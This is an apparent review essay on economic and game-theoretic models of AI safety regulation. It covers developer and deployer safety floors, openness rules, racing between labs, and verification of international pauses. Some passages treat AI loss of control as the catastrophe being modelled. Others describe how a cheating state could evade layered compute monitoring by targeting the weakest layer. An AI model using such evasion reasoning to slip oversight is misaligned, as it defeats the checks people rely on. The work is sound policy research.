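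A more doubtful assumption is that the deployer can only add to the developer's safety work. The revised version acknowledges that deployers can damage a model's safeguards when they adapt it. A deployer may also be unable to make up for safety work the developer doesn't do. Laufer's own article says that a medical software company can't easily identify vulnerabilities that it inherits from the original model. If so, deployers might be unable to meet their floor when a developer stops doing safety work, and the developer would then lose its customers.

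### A model without backfiring

Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models one developer and several competing deployers. The developer invests in safety first. Each deployer then negotiates a fee for using the developer's AI model, does more safety work and decides how much to sell. One of Tsoy's examples is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

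Accidents like these raise a deployer's costs, and safety training makes them rarer. Tsoy takes the relationship from neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data increases. If a deployer's model has had safety training equivalent to x examples, the deployer's cost per unit sold is

$$a+\frac{b}{x^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad x=k+n^{\rho}.$$

Here a is the cost with perfect training, b measures how much accidents add to that cost, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The deployer collects k examples and the developer collects n. Because ρ is between 0 and 1, each of the developer's more general examples is worth less to the deployer than one of its own.

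Suppose there are ten deployers and each finds it worthwhile to bring x up to 100. An example costs the developer 1 and a deployer 16, and ρ is 0.5. Each deployer pays a flat subscription that gives the developer half of the gains from the deal. Under the formulas, the developer then collects 1,600 examples, which count for 40 of the 100 each deployer wants, and each deployer adds 60 examples of its own.

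If the regulator requires every deployer to reach 90, nothing changes, because they all reach 100 anyway. If it requires 120, each deployer adds 80 examples instead of 60, and the developer still collects 1,600. Products become safer, but each deployer spends 320 more on training and saves less than that from the reduction in accidents. In general, Tsoy finds that floors never reduce safety but that strict ones reduce profits. Some deployers might then stop using AI, or the developer might leave the market.

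The developer in this example invests too little from the industry's point of view. If it collected 6,400 examples, they would be worth 80 to each deployer, which would then have to add only 20 itself. The extra 4,800 examples would save the deployers 6,400 altogether. But the developer would receive only half of that saving through higher fees, so it doesn't collect the extra examples.

A law requiring the developer to collect 6,400 examples would raise the industry's total profit by 1,600 but would not make the products safer, because the deployers would cut back their own work and stay at 100. A floor on the developer makes products safer only if it exceeds 10,000 examples, at which point the deployers do nothing. In Laufer's model, by contrast, a developer floor of 0.5 on its own raises final safety from 0.5 to 0.75. The models therefore differ on the effects of rules for developers as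 well as deployers.

In Tsoy's model, competition leads deployers to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's profit, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The products may still not be safe enough, since the industry's profit leaves out much of the harm to other people. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, which may not follow scaling laws. Shifting part of the deployers' existing liability for accidents to the developer raises the fees in the model but doesn't change the amount of safety work.

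### Where the disagreement comes from

Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to Laufer's quadratic costs and to the lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The costs determine how a deployer responds to a safer model. Laufer's deployer adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so the developer's work makes the final product safer. A floor can change this by giving the deployer a fixed target that it must meet even if the developer does nothing. Tsoy's deployers already have a fixed target of 100, so a weaker floor gives the developer no new reason to cut back.

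It also matters when the firms agree on the payment. In Laufer's model, they agree on a percentage before the developer invests, so the developer can leave more work to the deployer without compensating it. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, and a developer that has done less safety work gets a lower fee.

This difference in timing is enough to prevent backfiring, even with Laufer's costs. Suppose the firms wait until the developer has invested and then set a fixed fee that splits the remaining joint profit equally. Because the fee is fixed, the deployer keeps all the extra revenue it generates, so it adds 0.5 to safety. The developer still invests 0.25 and earns 0.1875, and final safety is 0.75. Now suppose the regulator imposes a deployer floor of 0.74. If the developer invested nothing, the deployer's costs would be 0.548 and the joint profit would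 be only 0.192. The developer's half would be 0.096, which is less than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it keeps investing.

Competition seems less important to the disagreement. In Tsoy's model, it raises or lowers the deployers' target, but they would have a target even without competition. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between deployers to future work.

Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between the models:

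- **Deployers' spending.** When a developer releases a safer model, deployers should cut their own safety work if Tsoy is right and continue as before if Laufer is right. Companies' testing budgets before and after a release would show which happens.
- **Contracts.** A long-term agreement to share revenue fits Laufer's model, whereas a fee that buyers negotiate for each new model fits Tsoy's. If developers charge the same price however safe the model is, they have more reason to leave safety to deployers.
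- **The effect of a weak rule.** If a government introduced a floor that most deployers already met, outside evaluators could test whether developers' models became less safe than similar models that the rule didn't affect.

The last test would be the most direct but the hardest to carry out, since a developer that sells one model to many industries will hardly change it because of a rule in one small industry. The EU's AI Act wouldn't provide a clean test either, because it imposes duties on both developers and deployers.

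Until such evidence exists, a regulator can avoid the range where the models disagree by setting the deployer floor above the current safety level. Both models predict that such a floor makes products safer, unless it is so strict that firms leave the market. But the regulator needs to know the current level, which may be difficult when it differs between industries.

### Rules that change how open a model is

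Regulation can also affect how much of a model the developer shares. Some developers release open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and modify. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but "open-source" has no settled definition for AI models. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a regulator has to choose a definition.

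They measure openness, ω, on a scale from almost 0 for a closed model to 1 for one that is completely public. The regulator sets a threshold θ, and a developer that stays below it pays a regulatory cost p. The firms first agree on the developer's share of the revenue, δ. The developer then chooses ω, and the deployer improves the model's performance from $q_0$ to $q_1$. Leaving out the cost of running the model, the profits are

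$$\begin{aligned}
\text{developer:}\quad & \bigl(\varepsilon\omega+\delta(1-\omega)\bigr)q_1-q_0\omega-p\ \text{(if }\omega<\theta)\\
\text{deployer:}\quad & \bigl(1-\delta(1-\omega)\bigr)q_1-\frac{(q_1-q_0)^2}{\omega}
\end{aligned}$$

Here ε is the reputational benefit to the developer of being open. Openness makes the model cheaper for the deployer to improve, but the developer gives up some revenue and has to prepare the model for release.

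Suppose the model is already good, with a performance of 1, the firms split the revenue equally and ε is 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model closed and each firm earns 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the developer opens the model just enough to comply if the regulatory cost of staying closed is above about 0.255. Its profit falls to 0.245, while the deployer's rises to 0.618. A stricter definition of "open" can lead to less openness. With a threshold of 0.5, complying would cause the developer a loss, so it keeps the model closed and pays the regulatory cost, or withdraws the model if that cost exceeds 0.5.

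For a weaker model, a threshold can benefit both firms. If performance is 0.1 and the firms split the revenue equally, each earns 0.05 from a closed model. Suppose instead that the developer takes 80% of the revenue and opens the model halfway. The deployer then raises performance to 0.25, and the developer earns 0.0625 and the deployer 0.105. Without regulation, the deployer can't rely on this deal, because a developer with an 80% share would earn 0.08 by keeping the model closed. A threshold of 0.5 with a regulatory cost above 0.0175 makes the developer's promise credible, as the two safety floors did in Laufer's model.

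Qiu and colleagues treat openness as generally beneficial and leave out its safety risks, including the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards. An exemption for open models could also interact badly with safety floors. If it released developers from their floor, only deployers would still have one, which can backfire in Laufer's model.

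## When rival developers slow down together

In Laufer's model, the developer and deployer both gain from rules that hold each to a promise. Rival developers have a similar problem with speed. Each might accept slower progress if the others slowed down too, but none wants to slow down alone.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from these calls and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily.

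The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September relies on firms' willingness to comply. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and Trump called it morally binding.

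*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that the commitment won't slow anyone down until developers lose more from safety failures than they gain from racing.

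### When racing costs more than it pays

Fudenberg and Koh make that comparison in a model of two firms, each of which can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research can make safe, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard λ is the chance of a disaster per year, given that none has happened yet. It can rise with the distance above the threshold, but the main result is easiest to see when λ is constant.

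A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If both "pace", moving along the safety threshold at speed g, each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β), but there is no risk.

A profit that grows at rate k and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − k) times its current yearly amount. A constant hazard reduces this value in the same way as a higher discount rate. For two firms that start level at the safety threshold, the values are

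$$\text{pacing: }\ \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad\qquad \text{racing: }\ \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right-hand side is the extra growth that racing brings. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, g is 0.5 and r is 0.3. Racing then adds 0.1 to the yearly growth rate, so the boundary is a hazard of 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster per year. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit and racing is worth 4. A firm that started racing would gain nothing, because its rival would see this and race too, leaving both with 4.

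At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 6.7 and pacing is still worth 5, so both firms prefer to race, although racing gives them a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. A private agreement to slow down would not help, since neither firm wants one. The case for a binding rule would have to rest on the harm to everyone else, which the firms' profits don't include.

### Two stable outcomes

A hazard above 0.1 makes joint pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the two are level, slowing down doesn't make the firm safer, because the rival will cross the threshold anyway. A firm that is slightly ahead can avoid the danger for a while by staying on the threshold until its rival catches up. But giving up part of its lead reduces its growth by (1 − g)α, or 0.25 in the example. Waiting is therefore worthwhile against a rival that never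 slows only if the hazard exceeds 0.25.

In the example, therefore, perpetual racing is stable at hazards below 0.25 and permanent joint pacing is stable at hazards above 0.1, so both are stable between 0.1 and 0.25. This middle range resembles the trust dilemma, because both firms do better by pacing but each has to believe that the other will respond to restraint with restraint. A binding rule could give them that belief. Neither firm would then want to break the rule, so enforcement would be much easier than at a hazard of 0.05.

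Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms that stay on the threshold give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the upper one from 0.25 to 0.1. Making accidents less likely can discourage pacing, as in the race between states that Stafford and colleagues studied. If a technical improvement cuts the hazard from 0.12 to 0.08, two firms that were pacing safely will start to race, and their chance of disaster within ten years will rise from zero to 55%.

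Whether the firms slow down also depends on where they start. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 but both firms are already above the threshold. They can pause until safety research catches up, but while they wait, their profits stop growing and the danger continues. With these numbers, they will pause only if the wait is shorter than about a year. If it is longer, they race forever, even though they would have paced from a safer start. An industry that delays its decision to slow down may therefore lose the incentive to do so.

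Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when λ is in the middle region and r + λ is less than α, as it is here, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing. A public regulator would have no reason to welcome that arrangement.

### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In practice, an AI company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival learns of the capability only when the firm deploys it.

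A firm that secretly races can now gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. If both then race at full speed, the rival never closes the gap. The threat of a race still deters cheating if the lead is small enough. The longest lag that allows joint pacing depends on the hazard. For the numbers above, the paper's formula gives these results.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which joint pacing can last |
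|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Transparency matters most just above the lower boundary. At a hazard of 0.12, firms can sustain a slowdown if they reveal their progress within six months, but not if they hide it for a year. Below 0.10, transparency doesn't help, because both firms prefer to race even when they can see everything.

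Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside each company, such as METR, could shorten the lag. It would only have to report how far and how fast the company was advancing, without revealing the company's methods. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is an example, despite the redactions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of rivals' capabilities often increased the risk, but teams in that model couldn't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and firms keep to the slower pace because they fear their rivals' response.

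### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, another economist, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about voluntary restraint. Gan models three firms developing AI through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use throughout the period for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers.

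Slower development reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. In Gan's baseline, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. Delay also adds risk because firms keep dangerous models in use for longer. If firms learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add to the risk, and neither racing firms nor a common rule would slow development.

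The firms go faster than they would collectively choose for two reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership, and a year's head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three, but each firm controls only a third of the total hazard and ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

Consider a firm that is deciding whether to delay by a month. Waiting costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, 2.75% in all. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. It will therefore wait only if a month of joint delay would reduce total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, hundredths. With N firms, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ for how much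 a head start matters, the condition is

$$V \ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where V is the hazard that a month of joint delay removes. A common rule, which sets the same research share for every firm, doesn't change anyone's odds of winning. Under such a rule the firms together would accept another month whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 hundredths, a standard 33 times easier to meet.

Gan compares the race with the common rule that maximises the firms' joint payoff, and then removes each force separately. (The 37 months below follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

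| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each firm counts all the hazard it causes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the firms already count all the hazard they cause, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The figures differ because the contest and the firms' neglect of hazard strengthen each other's effects. A firm that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to every advantage of speed, including the prize. Averaging the two figures attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

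### What the 75% means

Gan took two inputs, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgments. Gan also assumed that racing firms put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore isn't evidence that racing is this dangerous or that firms will race this fast. It estimates how much difference a common rule would make if both were true.

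When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, but the calibration fails at probabilities that low. In the example with two firms, a 10% risk spread over five years would be a hazard of 0.02 a year, well within the region where both firms prefer to race. So firms that share the typical researcher's view of the danger may see little reason to slow down for their own sake.

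The best common rule in the baseline is also close to a ban on capability research. The takeoff ends after 69 months only because computing power keeps doubling every six months and better models speed up the research. A milder rule would reduce the risk much less. If it could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the risk would still be 47%. Cutting every firm's research from 50% to 25% of computing power would delay the end by only four months and leave the risk at 66%.

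### One firm's restraint

Restraint achieves even less when only one firm practises it.

| Research share | Chance of catastrophe if all three firms adopt it | Chance of catastrophe if one firm adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 40% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 6% | 57% |

In the last row, the two rivals slow from 50% to 35% in response. With the third firm almost out of the contest, each rival already has nearly an even chance of the prize, so a further head start raises its expected payoff by a slightly smaller percentage. But one firm that almost stops its capability research still achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the firms' value, rivals might speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

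A voluntary promise by all three would not hold in this model either. At the agreed share, each firm could improve its odds by speeding up, and the others couldn't respond because every firm sets its share only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, which is why promises can hold without outside enforcement. The real industry is probably somewhere between the two models. Companies react to each other's releases, but a large training run takes months to plan, and a firm that learns late that a rival has sped up may be unable to catch up.

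### The Accord and open research

Gan applies the model to the Accord and finds that the Accord does not slow the race. The firms can still choose how much capability research to do, and each gains as much as before from going faster.

The audits could still make the race safer, although the Accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work. If the audits led every firm to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the firms would partly offset this by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. That is a larger reduction than one firm achieves by nearly stopping. If the firms also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4.1%.

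Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% if the firms kept to their old speed. But they would speed up in response, so the risk would fall only to 66%. The Accord's text mentions that it could be turned into law, which would make the audits compulsory but would not remove this incentive to speed up.

The Accord might help in a way the model leaves out. Each firm could learn from outside auditors, or at the companies' regular meetings, whether its rivals were accelerating. That would shorten the lag that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results, and firms could easily fake general assurances at a meeting.

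Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the firms as much as a common rule. If every firm published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from the same technology and none could get ahead. Extra research by one firm would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as the same increase at all three, and would add a third as much hazard. Each firm would therefore face the same trade-off between earlier arrival and added hazard as the industry as a whole.

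This result holds only if every finding is made public immediately. A firm that published its work six months late would have a six-month head start, and one that kept some research private could use it to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings. It doesn't count the danger from people who misuse open technology either, because Gan interprets the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI. The result explains why secrecy encourages racing, but it is a weak argument for publishing everything.

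### Would a joint slowdown restrain trade?

Competing firms that agree to slow down may look like a cartel, which limits supply to raise prices. A company could use safety as an excuse to delay a product that would hurt its profits. Gan notes that the Accord's plan for regular meetings to set standards may raise concerns under American antitrust law, and cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

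Some agreements between competitors are legal. According to Gan, the Justice Department's guidance is to judge joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. A speed limit set by law would also mean the firms didn't have to negotiate their own.

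Customers might gain something from a slowdown. If firms cut capability research from 50% of computing power to almost nothing, the share left for customers would rise from 45% to about 95%. Existing models could become cheaper or more widely available, while better ones would arrive later. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

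The other objection is that a common rule would protect the leading firms. Whether it would depends on what the rule limits. If every firm has to develop at the same reduced speed, the leader stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, however, the leader waits at the safety threshold while its rival continues at full speed until it catches up. A rule that capped capability at a safe level but let firms below the cap catch up would hold back the leader most. It would be harder to write, because someone would have to decide what level was safe.

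More competition also makes catastrophe more likely in Gan's model. Two racing firms devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three devote 50%, and four or five devote 95%, the most they can. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two firms to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, who called it a blessing that the country had at least five leading AI labs leapfrogging each other. That may well be true for customers, but the same rivalry makes a common rule more valuable, because the rule would let several firms stay in the market without rewarding the one that moves fastest.

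## Verifying an agreement between states

No authority can limit how fast two rival states develop AI in the way a government can limit its own firms. No court will fine a state that secretly trains a more powerful model, and the other state's most obvious punishment is to start racing again. An agreement therefore has to make each state better off than if it refused to join, and complying has to stay more attractive than cheating for as long as the agreement lasts.

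### What a state gains by racing alone

How much verification an agreement needs depends on what a state gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still develops AGI first with probability x, less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both countries’ payoffs fall by c, which represents the risks of misuse, war and loss of control over the AI.

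When the rival stays at baseline, accelerating changes a country's payoff by

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)-c.$$

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this value is positive and a trust dilemma if it is negative. As in the game between two developers, a large enough shared loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone comes first a quarter of the time. Each country's payoffs are then as follows.

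| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Holds back alone | 30 | 10 |

If the harm from a race is set at 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30, a country does better by holding back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is doing the same. At 200, it needs to be only 10% sure. Verification can therefore be quite unreliable and still support an agreement, provided that both governments think a race is dangerous enough.

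Abraham and colleagues also consider a race in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries profit from ordinary AI progress until then. Mutual restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, mutual restraint is stable if it earns a country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 10.

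### The case for each dilemma

The usual argument for racing is that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this argument. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a version with numbers. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all mental work, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. Suppose it also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will then go ahead. An agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

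Katzke and Futerman think the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this would make trying to win dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow the country's democracy.

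In the illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. It should hold back if it thinks its rival has at least a one-in-nine chance of doing so. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the threshold would be one in two, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is strongest against people who expect a decisive military advantage. A government that expects only a useful economic lead has less to fear from winning, but also less reason to race.

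Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its system causes a catastrophe for both. Let C be the harm from a catastrophe, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. If two equally capable states compete for a prize that the loser doesn't share, their formulas give these results:

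- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a race game could create conditions for cooperation.

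Unequal states may not reach an agreement even when the danger is greater. Suppose C is 2 and one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses even if the other state races, and the other state races because it would otherwise almost certainly lose. The weaker state is in the same position as the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model.

A "pause" in this model is also milder than a ban, since one of the pausing states eventually wins, with full precautions. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, American opinion polls and the AI safety summits. These sources are weak evidence of what the leaders of the United States and China would give up. Two of the paper's authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

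The two camps mostly agree on the game theory but disagree about how great governments believe the shared danger is. Nobody can observe that belief directly, so it is prudent to design an agreement for a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring that deters cheating in that case would be more than enough in a trust dilemma.

### Deterring a secret advance

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes a prisoner's dilemma and asks whether monitoring can sustain a pause. Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop capability research but continue safety research. Each values its survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4. Each expects half of the control unless one of them breaks out, meaning that it advances and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. The model subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff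 for development and 0.2 for pausing. Gan chose these numbers for illustration.

| | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then decide privately whether to comply. When one country cheats, monitoring produces an average of m pieces of evidence per month. The other country has a response window of w months in which evidence is still useful. If it learns of the violation in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the country would get 0.6 by waiting.

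A cheating country escapes detection throughout the window with probability $e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})\le 2.5,$$

which means

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w}\approx\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

With a window of 12 months, a rate of 0.032 findings per month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, monitoring takes 31 months on average to expose a violation and has only a 32% chance of doing so within that window. Even that chance deters a country from cheating, because it would risk losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

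With the same figures, a breakout attempted anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government might attempt one because it valued control more than its rival thought it did, or because it miscalculated. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At Gan's cost of 27 per unit of m, that would cost each country 5.2, more than the whole agreement is worth.

Price also limits ordinary deterrence. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. Deterrence requires at least 0.383/w findings per month, where w is the window in months, so the window must be at least 6.9 months. Even then, racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

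### Why the window shrinks

The leader's response window is the time a cheating follower would need to catch up. In Gan's example, the window is initially 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind. Copying the leader accounts for about four fifths of the follower's initial progress, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore catch up faster.

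| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would prefer the payoff of 1.0 from racing to an agreement with that much monitoring. An inspector who measured only the gap between the two countries' AI systems would see no change.

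The date is sensitive to Gan's assumptions.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race | 2.9 |
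| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by ending it. If the leader would do better than the follower in a race, the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat. A follower with the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time at the original price of monitoring but enough at half that price.

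These dates matter for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. On Gan's numbers, monitoring would not support a pause that long even at half the price. The countries could plan an earlier restart or limit the number of new chips.

Two of the assumptions are especially doubtful. Gan assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower overtakes it. In the simulation, however, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be the first, after restarting, to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower's breakout is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it militarily.

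The risks in the game are also much lower than in Gan's simulation of the race, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Six months of safety research would make a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but the agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater danger makes both countries want an agreement more but also less willing to carry out the only punishment available.

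A government may also hesitate for political reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a country responded to only half of its findings, it would need twice as many to deter cheating, or 0.064 per month even at the start. That is more than either country in Gan's example would pay for.

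### Where the findings would come from

Gan's m is a single number that inspectors would have to produce with real methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Security features built into the chips could record what the chips do. Network taps could intercept the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use to check it against the work their owner reports. The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

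Each layer can help to establish whether the chips did the work their owner reported, whether that work follows the rules, whether known data centres did any unreported work, and whether there are any hidden data centres.

A cheating state needs to get past the inspectors on only one of these questions, and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose that over the response window, three layers have independent chances of 30%, 20% and 10% of exposing a false report, which together give a 50% chance of catching it. If only two layers can reveal a hidden data centre, with chances of 15% and 10%, they find it 24% of the time. The agreement's detection rate is then 24%, which is too low to deter cheating in Gan's example, and improving the detection of false reports wouldn't raise it.

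Verification is therefore weakest on the question for which all the layers together provide the least reliable evidence. One weak layer does little harm if others cover the same question. As an exception, Baker and colleagues note that a state could combine several kinds of violation, each too small for inspectors to notice.

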